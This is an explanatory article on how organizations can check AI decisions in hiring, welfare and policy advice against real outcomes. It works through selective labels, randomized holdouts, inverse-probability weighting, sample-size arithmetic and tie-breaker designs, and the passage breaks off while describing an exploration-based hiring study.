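# Creating outcome feedback for AI decisions in hiring, welfare and policy advice

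## Why many AI decisions are never checked against their results

Outcome feedback is information about how a decision turned out, which can be compared with what the decision-maker expected. Many organizations that use AI systems to make decisions about people get very little of it. Employers use these systems to screen job applicants, benefit agencies use them to pick claims for investigation, and governments have begun to ask them for policy advice. All three work in slow-feedback domains, where outcomes arrive late, appear for only some cases, or have too many causes to trace to one decision. The stakes are large in hiring alone, since over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

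### Three decisions and what becomes of them

Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for a supervisor's job. A vendor's screening model marks one applicant "do not recommend", and no recruiter opens her file. For the people it does hire, the company could check the model's choices against appraisals, promotions and resignations over the following months and years, but most employers don't. SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, found in its 2026 benchmarking survey that 20% of organizations measure the quality of their hires, the same share as in 2025. For the rejected applicant, the company has no performance to measure. If she does very well at a competitor, neither the company nor the vendor finds out.

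In the next case, a welfare agency's model gives a housing claim a high risk score, so the agency sends an inspector to the claimant. The agency learns fairly soon, perhaps within weeks, whether the claim was correct, mistaken or fraudulent. But it doesn't learn this about the low-scoring claims that nobody visited, so it cannot tell how much fraud the model misses, or whether visits to randomly chosen claimants would have found just as much. The inspector's report is also unlikely to record how the visit affected the claimant, for example if it delayed a payment and the claimant missed a month's rent.

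In the last case, a labour ministry asks a language model whether to fund a training scheme for the long-term unemployed. The model recommends the scheme and predicts that it will raise participants' employment by five percentage points. Over the next two or three years, payroll and tax records show whether participants find work, and the ministry's statisticians can see this if somebody links the records. Nobody can see how the same people would have fared without the scheme, or what the wage subsidy that the ministry rejected would have achieved.

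### Four obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is that results take time to appear. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) collected 207 evaluations of job programmes. The effects on employment were typically 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year after a programme ended, 3 to 5 in the second, and 5 to 12 after that. After twelve months, a ministry would probably judge its AI adviser's prediction of a five-point rise to be wrong, and might close a programme that was about to work. Early results can also rank programmes wrongly, because help with job search tends to have about the same effect early and late, while the effect of training grows. By the time the results are reliable, the ministry may have replaced the model that made the prediction.

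When a system rejects a case, waiting longer will not reveal what would have happened if it had been accepted. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing this problem as a graduate student advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the model was stricter than the human loan officers, repayment records showed whether the model was right. Where the model would have lent but the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes it in child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate. The benefit agency is in the same position. In hiring, an employer sees how its bad hires perform but not how the good applicants it rejected would have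 performed, so its experience gives it reasons to become stricter and almost none to become more lenient. Estimating the missing outcomes from similar accepted cases is risky because people also act on information they do not record. A loan officer, for example, may have had an unrecorded reason to refuse an applicant whose papers looked good. D'Amour notes that such unrecorded inputs prevent an unbiased estimate.

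Outcomes that do arrive have many causes, and one of them may be the decision itself. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story about an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and his predictions were always correct because his hands were spreading it. A milder case occurs in hiring when a company gives its top-scoring recruits the best mentors. The recruits do well, and the score looks like a good predictor even if the mentoring made the difference. For the ministry, the main complication is the economy. Card and colleagues found larger average effects for programmes run during recessions, so the same advice can look better or worse depending on the year. Other reforms can also affect outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention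 Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk scores for defendants, but warns that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of wider changes in how prosecutors work.

The remaining obstacle is that some decisions are rarely repeated. A screener may judge thousands of people in a week, but a ministry might launch a national training scheme only once in several years. An adviser who tosses a coin will be right about three schemes in a row one time in eight, so a short run of successes is weak evidence of skill. Large public projects have the same problem, since a railway offers few lessons about an IT system. Governments have also often had no plan to learn from these projects. According to the Evaluation Task Force, the UK government unit that promotes impact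 studies, a 2019 review found that only 8% of spending on major projects had suitable plans for measuring impact. The unit's own review in 2025 found good evaluation plans at 34% of projects, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second measures the share of projects rather than spending. The UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) lists 213 projects in the portfolio, costing £996.3 billion, and sets a deadline of March 2028 for the next full review.

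None of the four obstacles prevents a programmer from learning whether AI-written code passes its tests. The tests run in seconds, and every attempt gets a result, including the ones the programmer throws away. The programmer can also run two versions on the same input, keep everything else fixed, and compare the results, and can do this ten thousand times overnight. Tests can be badly chosen, though, and a program that passes them all may still be useless to the people who need it.

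Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the right judgment, and "wicked" when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. They consider a kind environment necessary for accurate intuition, and that applies to people as much as to software. Even a recruiter with twenty years' experience has never seen how rejected applicants would have done, so an employer cannot simply treat the recruiter's opinion as the correct answer when checking a model's decisions.

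### Error, bias and the counterfactual

An error is the difference between what the decision-maker expected in a single case and what happened. For example, a screener might expect a recruit to stay for two years, but she leaves after three months. Any system that predicts human lives will make many errors. Some predictions will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and over many cases these errors tend to cancel out.

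Bias is error that tends in one direction across many cases, so it does not cancel out. A model that on average underrates applicants over fifty is biased in this statistical sense, whether or not anyone involved is prejudiced. More data of the same kind will reduce the effect of random error, but it will not remove bias that comes from how the data was produced. For example, an employer that doubles its number of hires still has no records on the people it rejected.

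To judge a decision, as opposed to a prediction, one also needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same case under the other decision. Statisticians write the two possibilities as potential outcomes. For a given jobseeker, let $Y(1)$ be 1 if she would have a job in three years after joining the training scheme, and 0 if not. Let $Y(0)$ be the same thing for the case where she stays out. The effect of the scheme on her is

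$$Y(1) - Y(0)$$

and only one of the two terms ever comes about. If she joins and finds work, the ministry learns that $Y(1) = 1$. It does not learn whether she would have found work anyway, in which case the scheme did nothing for her. No amount of record-keeping fixes this for one person. What the ministry can estimate is an average: the employment rate among people who joined, minus the rate among comparable people who did not. Nearly all the difficulty is in the word "comparable". If the keenest jobseekers signed up first, the difference between the two groups is partly a measure of keenness.

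### Accurate, even-handed, useful

Someone who asks whether an AI system works may want to know whether it is accurate, whether it treats groups differently, or whether using it makes things better. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Liu and colleagues give several examples. The news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that its overall accuracy was similar to the vendor's own figures. But its errors about Black defendants were disproportionately scores that were too high. In American healthcare, a widely used algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had poorer access to care, and researchers found large disparities when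 they measured need more directly. A tool's accuracy is always measured against some recorded quantity, which may be the wrong one.

An accurate tool is not necessarily useful either. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's system for warning schools of likely dropouts had little or no effect on how students did. In a large pilot in employment services, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that named the best programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. By contrast, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial.

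How people use a score can also create a difference between groups. A 2011 Kentucky law made judges give more weight to risk scores. Judges became more lenient overall, but more so toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same risk level. Before the law, that difference had been negligible. An auditor who tested only the scoring formula would have missed the change, because it came from the judges' decisions.

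### When many organizations use one model

A small bias matters more when many organizations use the same model. Suppose every screening model is accidentally biased for or against applicants over fifty, typically by 4 percentage points. If a hundred equally large employers each use a separately built model, the biases mostly cancel out, and the typical bias across the whole market is about 0.4 points (4 divided by the square root of 100). If they all use one model, the whole market has that model's bias, typically 4 points. Across a million applications from people over fifty, the number who pass screening would typically shift by about 4,000 with separate models and about 40,000 with a shared one.

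This arithmetic depends on the separate models leaning independently, which is doubtful. Models that learned from similar past hiring decisions may well lean the same way, and so may human recruiters. To the extent that they do, their leans were never cancelling out across the market, and a shared model adds less harm than the example suggests.

Employers that use the same model also repeat its errors about individuals, so an applicant misjudged at one gets the same misjudgment at the next. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa named this worry "algorithmic blackballing". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which every firm hires purely by one algorithm's ranking, on the reasoning that if even this is fairly harmless, milder forms of sharing probably are too. The size of the harm is in dispute, but there is evidence that the repetition is real. Bommasani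 and colleagues studied one vendor's models at 156 employers and found more applicants rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Workday, a company that sells hiring software, told a US court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the period at issue in a lawsuit. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, four plaintiffs over forty who joined the original claimant, Derek Mobley, allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview. They attribute this to age discrimination in its recommendation system. The order decided only whether applicants to different employers could proceed as one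 group, not whether the allegation is true.

When many employers use the same model, any bias in it spreads to all of them but also becomes easier to measure. An employer with 60 applicants aged over 50 cannot tell a 4-point gap from chance, but a vendor that pools the records of a hundred such employers has 6,000 applicants and a much better chance of doing so. Pooling works only to the extent that the model is the same for every employer. Workday argued in court that its tools' effects could vary between employers, for instance where a tool trains itself on each client's workforce. The judge did not accept this as a reason to treat the applicants separately, but a statistician would want to check it. Pooled totals can also hide gaps in individual jobs, since a bias against a group in one job can offset a bias in its favour in another.

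### Four ways to produce the missing feedback

Four methods can supply some of the missing information. In a randomized holdout, an organization picks a share of cases at random, decides them without the AI system or against its recommendation, and compares the results with those of the other cases. Long-term follow-up uses surveys or administrative records to track how people's lives go for years after a decision. A correspondence audit submits matched applications that differ in one trait, such as a name, and compares the responses. A conditional prediction market lets traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and refunds the bets if it doesn't. The market's prices provide a forecast before the government decides.

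The holdout is the most direct test of whether using a system makes things better, and the audit is the most direct test of whether it treats groups differently. Follow-up is used to compare predictions with outcomes that arrive late. The market produces a numerical forecast of a policy's results, which people can later compare with what happens.

Before using any method to check AI decisions, an organization needs to know what it costs, how it could harm the people tested, and how long it takes to produce an answer. For example, a welfare claimant selected at random for inspection has to produce the same documents as one the model flagged. The organization also needs to know which errors the method would miss even when carried out correctly. An audit with invented applicants can show that a screener prefers one name to another, but it cannot show whether the screener picks people who do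 the job well, because invented applicants never start work.

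## How a randomized holdout works and how large it must be

In a randomized holdout, the employer uses a lottery to interview or hire some people the system would have rejected, which gives the employer records on them. Ordinary accuracy checks are a poor substitute because they use records only of people the system approved. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated an approval system that retrains on the outcomes of its own approvals. In one version, the starting data contained no successful cases from a group that made up 15% of the population. The model rejected the whole group in every later round, and because rejected people produce no outcomes, nothing corrected the error. The study measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random successful case above a random unsuccessful one. On the records each system had collected,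 the flawed model scored 0.81 and a model with representative starting data scored 0.80, so an analyst with only those records would have picked the flawed model. On an unbiased sample of the population, the flawed model scored 0.66 and the other scored 0.76.

### The procedure

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its screening system picks better people than its recruiters would.

1. The system scores every applicant, including those about to enter the holdout. For held-out applicants, the employer stores the score and shows it to nobody. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. The stored scores show later which decisions the system would have changed.
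2. A computer draws lots and records each applicant's chance of selection. Staff must have no influence over the draw. Sending every even-numbered file to the holdout is fine unless a clerk can choose the numbers.
3. For the drawn applicants, the employer bypasses the system or overrides it.
4. The employer hides both the draw and the score from the people who will judge the outcome, such as line managers who write appraisals.
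5. Everyone waits for a period that the employer fixed in advance, say twelve months.
6. An analyst compares the average outcome in the two groups, counting every applicant in the group that the lottery assigned.

The lottery makes the two groups comparable. Applicants who are keen, lucky or related to an employee end up in both groups in about equal proportions, so a difference in average outcomes that is too large to be chance comes from how the employer made its decisions.

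An employer can test the system by bypassing it or overriding it. In a bypass, a recruiter decides without seeing the score, so the employer can compare the system with the old way of working. But if recruiters reject the same people as the system does, the employer learns almost nothing new about those people. In an override, the employer does the opposite of what the system recommends, for example by interviewing an applicant the system rejected. This tests the rejections directly, but usually costs more per case.

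### Weighting the sample back to the whole population

When every case has the same chance of selection, a plain average of the outcomes is enough. But the chances often differ. A benefit agency might investigate every claim that scores as suspicious and only a few of the others, so a plain average over the investigated claims would mostly reflect the suspicious ones. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each investigated claim by one divided by its chance of selection. A claim with a 1 in 20 chance then represents itself and 19 similar claims that the agency did not investigate.

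Here is an invented agency with 10,000 claims:

| Risk score | Claims | Chance of investigation | Investigated | Wrong claims found | Weight | Estimated wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1 in 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 1 in 10 | 300 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Low | 6,000 | 1 in 20 | 300 | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | | 1,600 | 436 | | 820 |

Of the claims that inspectors opened, 27% were wrong, but the weighted estimate for all claims is 8.2%. About 420 of the 820 wrong claims, just over half, have scores below the level that triggers an automatic investigation. The agency could not have learned this from its high-scoring claims alone.

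In symbols, if $S$ is the set of observed cases, $y_i$ the outcome of case $i$, $p_i$ its chance of selection and $N$ the number of cases in the population, the estimated average outcome is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased because a case selected with probability $p_i$ is given a weight of $1/p_i$, so it counts once on average. This fails for any case with no chance of selection, since no weight can make up for a case that never appears. The estimate is also noisy. One more wrong claim among the 300 low-scoring ones would have raised the total by 20, and the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 820 runs from about 690 to 950.

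### How many cases it takes

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time.

The sample size follows from these two choices. With $n$ cases in each group and an outcome that occurs at a rate of about $p$, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. A two-sided test at 5% requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference $d$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so 2.80 in all. Setting $d$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

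$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounded the constant up to 16 and recommended memorizing it. The rate $p$ is the average of the two rates being compared. For 20% against 30% (average 25%), the formula with the unrounded constant gives 294 cases per group. MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, lists 295 in its table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*.

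If the average rate is 20%, the numbers are:

| Difference to detect | Cases per group | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 2 percentage points | about 6,300 | about 12,600 |
| 1 percentage point | about 25,000 | about 50,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample needed, so a medium-sized employer can't answer most of the questions it would like to. Suppose an employer hires 500 people a year, 20% of whom leave within twelve months. If it picks half of them with the AI system and half without, one year of hiring is enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points between the two groups' leaving rates. Detecting a 5-point gap takes four years of hiring, a 2-point gap 25 years, and a 1-point gap 100 years.

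Few employers would put half their hiring in a holdout. If the held-out share is $h$, the total number of cases needed is

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,p(1-p)}{d^2\,h(1-h)}$$

With a tenth of hires held out, the smallest gap the employer can detect in its first year is 17 points, and it needs eleven years to detect a 5-point gap. An employer of this size therefore cannot check its screening system on its own unless the system is extremely good or bad.

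A vendor that scores a million applications a year could hold out 1% of them, or 10,000. That is enough to detect a gap of about 1.1 percentage points in any outcome it can observe for every applicant, such as whether recruiters who cannot see the score think the person deserves an interview. Outcomes on the job are harder to measure because most applicants are never hired. If one application in 50 leads to a hire, the holdout yields 200 hires, and the smallest detectable gap in early departures is about 8 points. To detect a gap of 1.6 points, the vendor would have to hold out half of all applications. Its clients would also have to report who stayed and who left.

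These figures are for the whole population. To detect the same gap within a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the vendor needs ten times as many applications in total.

### What the held-out cases cost

A holdout costs money when the system makes better decisions than whatever replaces it. Per case, the expected cost is

$$C = h \times L$$

where $h$ is the share of cases held out and $L$ is the average loss per overridden decision. The average includes decisions that would have come out the same either way and so lose nothing.

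Suppose 18% of the people the system picks leave within a year, against 22% of those whom recruiters pick alone. If each early departure costs the employer \$15,000, the average loss is $0.04 \times 15{,}000 = 600$ dollars per held-out hire. Holding out a tenth of hires costs \$60 per hire across the company, or \$30,000 a year for 500 hires. The employer then needs about 8,700 hires to detect the 4-point gap, which takes 17 years and costs about \$520,000 in total. Holding out half costs \$150,000 a year but needs only about 3,100 hires, which takes a little over six years and costs about \$940,000 in total.

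Nobody knows $L$ before the test, because the test is what measures it. If the system is useless, $L$ is zero and the holdout costs only its administration. If the system makes things worse, $L$ is negative and the holdout saves money from the first day. The formula doesn't account for who bears the loss. An employer bears the cost of a bad hire, but a claimant whom the lottery picks for an inspection bears much of the burden herself.

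Holdouts can also supply clean data for the next version of the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Doctors give aspirin to pregnant women with a high risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Aspirin prevents some cases, so women with the warning signs develop the condition less often than they would without it, and a score retrained on all patients will underestimate their risk. The more cases the old score helped prevent, the larger this error will be. Doctors treat women in a holdout without using the score, so data from these women is free of this distortion.

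Each held-out woman goes without the benefit of the score, but a larger holdout makes the next score more accurate for everyone else. With $n$ cases held out of $N$, the total cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost of a case without the score and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost with a score trained on $n$ cases, which falls as $n$ grows. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best holdout at about 10,000, or 2.6%. They had to use synthetic data to work out how fast the score improves, and a second method of estimation gave about 13,000. The choice hardly matters, because the two sizes lead to almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases (8,172 and 8,164). Costs rise faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large, so they advise erring on the large side.

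### Drawing lots only near the cut-off

A flat lottery sometimes overturns decisions that were almost certainly right. A tie-breaker design avoids this by drawing lots only among borderline cases. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) describes the simplest version, which uses two thresholds instead of a single cut-off. Everyone above the upper threshold gets the treatment, nobody below the lower one does, and a lottery decides for those in between. Researchers in Nebraska used this design to study financial aid for students.

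The alternative without any lottery is a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how much a lottery adds. If $\Delta$ is the share of cases in the lottery, the design is

$$1 + 3\Delta^2(2-\Delta^2)$$

times as informative as regression discontinuity. A full randomized trial, with $\Delta = 1$, is four times as informative, so it reaches the same precision with a quarter of the cases. The cost of misallocated treatments grows with $\Delta^2$. Randomizing the middle half of cases therefore gives 2.3 times the information of regression discontinuity, which is 58% of what a full trial would give, at a quarter of the full trial's cost.

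That trade-off is good, but it depends on assumptions that suit scholarships better than screening. The calculation assumes that half of all cases get the treatment and that outcomes rise or fall in a straight line with the score. An employer that interviews 5% of applicants is far from meeting the first assumption, and a sceptic of the system would question the second. If the model wrongly puts a whole group at the bottom of the ranking, as in the simulation by Chien and colleagues, a lottery near the cut-off never includes that group. A tie-breaker therefore tests whether the cut-off is in the right place with the least sacrifice, but is poorly suited to detecting a badly wrong ranking.

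The best design is different when only a few cases can get the treatment. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) works out an example in which about 15% of subjects get it. If a higher score may never lower a subject's chance of treatment, the most informative design treats the top 14.7% outright and gives everyone else the same 0.34% chance. With a million applicants, this design would accept about 2,900 by lot from all those the system rejected.

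### Exploration, and what tax audits show about it

An algorithm can also adjust the lottery as results come in. Computer scientists call this exploration. The system gives up some immediate reward to try options about which it has little data. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks at random in a small fixed share of cases and otherwise takes the option with the best predicted result. Optimistic methods add a bonus to uncertain predictions, so the system tries those cases more often. If results arrive quickly, exploration can lose less reward than a fixed lottery, because the system soon stops trying options that have turned out badly. Much of this advantage disappears when results are slow, and Owen and Varian left such methods out of their comparison because they assumed that outcomes would arrive too late.

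Tax authorities face this trade-off because they want each audit to recover as much money as possible, but they also want to estimate how much tax the whole population underpays. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. The study, conducted with the US Internal Revenue Service, used the agency's audits of randomly drawn tax returns from 2006 to 2014. Since every return had an audit result, the researchers could simulate different selection rules and compare each rule's estimates with the figure from the full set of audits. In each simulated year, a rule chose 600 returns out of more than 10,000, and their audit results became available a year later.

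Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, first selects for audit a set number of returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It then converts the predictions for the rest into selection weights, using a curve that can be adjusted from flat, which makes the choice nearly random, to steep, which strongly favours returns with high predicted underpayment. It sorts these returns into bins with similar weights, draws a bin with probability proportional to its average weight, and picks a return at random from that bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can use inverse-probability weighting to estimate the average for all taxpayers. A minimum chance for each bin keeps the inverse-probability weights from becoming extreme.

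| Selection rule | Tax recovered | Audits that found under \$200 | Bias of population estimate | Spread of estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | \$12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Greedy (highest predictions only) | \$43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Optimistic | \$42.4m | 38.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Epsilon-greedy | \$41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, favouring revenue | \$41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
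| Adaptive bin sampling, favouring precision | \$40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Purely greedy selection recovered the most money, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped for all the rules except random selection. But its estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16%, because a greedy model learns mostly from returns that looked suspicious and has little data on ordinary ones. Adaptive bin sampling almost eliminated this bias and recovered about 5% less money. Random selection recovered less than a third as much as greedy selection, and more than half of its audits fell on people who owed little or nothing extra.

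The new method's estimates were right on average but varied so much that a typical one missed by 25% to 31%, as the table's last column shows. A typical greedy estimate missed by about 19%, counting both bias and spread. An agency that needed one estimate this year, from 600 audits, might therefore do better with the greedy method. But the new method's errors shrink as the agency adds audits or averages over years, while the greedy method's bias can persist through any number of audits. Without a random sample, an agency that has to defend its figure in public also can't show how large that bias is.

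The optimistic rule audited high earners more often than the greedy rule did but recovered no more money. Henderson and colleagues found that predictions were less reliable at high incomes, and an optimistic rule cannot easily separate uncertainty caused by scarce data from inherent variability in the outcome. More trials reduce only the first. Exploration that favours uncertain cases is therefore useful for an employer that has hardly ever hired from some college, but wasteful for jobs in which nobody's performance is predictable.

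### Phased rollout

An organization that cannot switch a system on everywhere at once can choose the order at random. A benefit agency with 40 offices might start ten of them each quarter and compare the offices that have the system with those still waiting. This adds no delay, since the rollout would have been staggered anyway. Managers also accept it more easily than a permanent holdout because every office eventually gets the system.

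Assigning whole offices yields less information than assigning individual cases, because cases from the same office resemble each other. With $m$ cases per office and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required sample grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 40 offices with 250 cases each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 6, so 10,000 cases carry as much information as 1,700 independent ones. If half the offices have the system and the outcome rate is 20%, the smallest detectable difference between the two groups rises from 2.2 percentage points to 5.5. Phased rollout also ends the comparison once every office has the system. An agency that completes the rollout in a year and wants to measure outcomes after three years can compare only the people whose cases it handled during that first year.

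### How holdouts fail

The most common failure is probably that staff ignore the draw. For example, a recruiter told to interview a randomly chosen reject can avoid it by citing a scheduling problem. If staff ignore a fifth of the draws, the measured gap shrinks to four-fifths of its true size, and the employer needs 56% more cases to detect it. Dropping those cases from the analysis makes matters worse, because staff had reasons for ignoring those particular draws, so the remaining applicants are no longer a random sample.

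The standard remedy is to compare everyone by the group the lottery assigned them to, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. To estimate the effect where staff complied, the analyst divides the gap by the share of draws that changed the decision, so a 4-point gap with 80% compliance becomes 5 points. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, apply the same reasoning to AI advice, which people are free to reject. Dividing this way assumes that a recommendation never pushes anyone towards the opposite decision, which may not hold for a recruiter who resents the software.

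A case-by-case lottery can also mismeasure a tool's effect when the treatment of one case affects the next. Its arithmetic assumes that a recruiter or judge handles each file independently. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that a judge who sees a score only half the time may never get into the habit of using it. Suppose she would follow 70% of the tool's recommendations if she saw them in every case, but only 50% if she saw them in half. If following every recommendation would raise detentions by 25 percentage points, the tool's effect in full use is 17.5 points, but the trial measures 12.5. The trial can also overstate the effect if a judge who tires of frequent "high risk" warnings pays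 more attention to them when half are withheld.

The Wisconsin trial's researchers looked for such spillovers and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test compared different orders of cases while the share with scores stayed the same, so it could not detect an effect of the share. When they reran the trial's data with simulated judges who needed frequent exposure, the measured effect for some groups of defendants changed by up to ten times. Because they assumed this behaviour rather than observing it, the result shows only how large the problem could be.

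Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of decision aids and found that only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use. They propose randomizing decision-makers instead of cases. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. The late starters show the tool's effect on first use, and comparing them with long-time users shows the effect of habit. For example, a tool might raise the share of correct decisions by 6 percentage points at first, then lower it by 8 as people stop thinking for themselves, leaving it 2 points below where it started. The people who stop using the tool show whether their own skills have changed.

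This design removes the bias but needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing over-reliance on a tool, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to have a smaller total error than a case-by-case lottery when habits were strong, and more than about 3,700 when they were weak. The median trial in the review had 89. An employer with a dozen recruiters is probably better off with the case-by-case lottery, as long as it keeps the likely direction of the bias in mind.

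Cases can also affect each other through a shared limit. If there are only ten interview slots, a rejected applicant who is randomly given one takes it from somebody else, and the employer has to count that person's lost chance among the holdout's harms. Staff who use the score all day also learn what raises it and start to judge held-out files the same way. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving held-out cases to separate staff where that is ethically acceptable.

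When outcomes are slow, the model may change before the results arrive. If a vendor updates its system every quarter and the outcome takes a year, the employer gets results for a version no longer in use. The employer can freeze the version for the length of the trial and forgo improvements, or it can test the policy of using whatever version is current. Even a frozen version is hard to define when the system is a language model. Wang and Baiocchi note that its output depends on each user's prompts and can adapt to each user over time, so two recruiters may in effect have different tools.

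If the lottery gave some rejected applicants a chance of being hired, the employer can still use some of the data after updating the model. The employer can run the new model over the stored applications and compute the weighted average outcome of the people it would have chosen. This works for any number of later versions, until the applicants or the job have changed so much that the old outcomes are out of date.

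Finally, the person who grades the outcome may know how the system scored the recruit. A manager who has heard that a recruit was "one of the random ones" may take an ordinary mistake as proof that the system was right to reject him. If this knowledge adds 5 percentage points to the share of held-out recruits with poor appraisals, a system with no skill will appear to have a 5-point advantage, and a larger sample will make the false result more convincing. Payroll data are less prone to this bias than appraisals but not free of it, since the same manager decides whom to dismiss. Keeping the score and the random selection out of the personnel file from the start guards against the bias.

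## Holdouts and randomized trials in hiring

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces ran what may still be the clearest holdout in personnel selection. Its psychologists gave would-be pilots several tests and combined the results into one score. Men with low scores normally never reached flight school, so nobody knew how they would have done. To find out, the Army Air Forces sent about a thousand men to pilot training regardless of their scores and recorded who passed.

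Robert Thorndike, one of the programme's psychologists, reported the results in *Personnel Selection* (1949). Among all 1,036 men, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the 136 men (the top 13%) who would have met the stricter standard that the service adopted later in the war, the correlation was 0.18. For a test of hand and foot coordination, the correlation was 0.40 among all the men and −0.03 among the 136. If the service had only had records on high scorers, it might have dropped the coordination test as worthless.

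Statisticians call this shrinkage range restriction. When everyone has a high score, the scores differ little, and health, instructors and luck explain most of who passes. A standard formula predicts the effect:

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among everyone, $r'$ is the correlation among the high scorers, and $u$ is the spread of scores among the high scorers divided by the spread among everyone. For the top 13% of a bell curve, $u$ is 0.43, so a correlation of 0.64 should fall to 0.34. An employer can also run the formula backwards to correct for the missing low scorers, but from 0.18 this gives 0.39, far below the true 0.64. Chance may account for much of that error, since there were only 136 men, but few employers have many more hires than that in one job.

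An employer that checks a screening model against its own hires is in the same position as an analyst who has records on only those 136 men. The employer also lacks some of the Air Forces' advantages. The Air Forces could order men into training, learned the results within months, and removed weak pilots in flight school before they reached combat.

### Hiring as exploration

Few employers would hire people regardless of their scores, but they could give some interviews to applicants unlike those they already know about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) estimates the effect of doing this at a Fortune 500 company that hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. It uses data on 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on the online application alone, and only about 10% of interviews led to a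 hire.

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two algorithms. One is the ordinary kind, a supervised learning model. From the 2,617 applicants whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, it estimates how education, work history and other traits relate to the chance that an interview ends in a hire. It then picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The other algorithm, called upper confidence bound or UCB, makes the same kind of prediction but adds an exploration bonus for unusual applicants:

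$$\text{score} = \hat{Y}(x) + \alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})'\,V^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

Here $\hat{Y}(x)$ is the predicted chance of a hire for an applicant with traits $x$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average applicant. The matrix $V$ adds up how much the traits have varied among people in the data so far, so it grows as data accumulate. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.96, which makes the score the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

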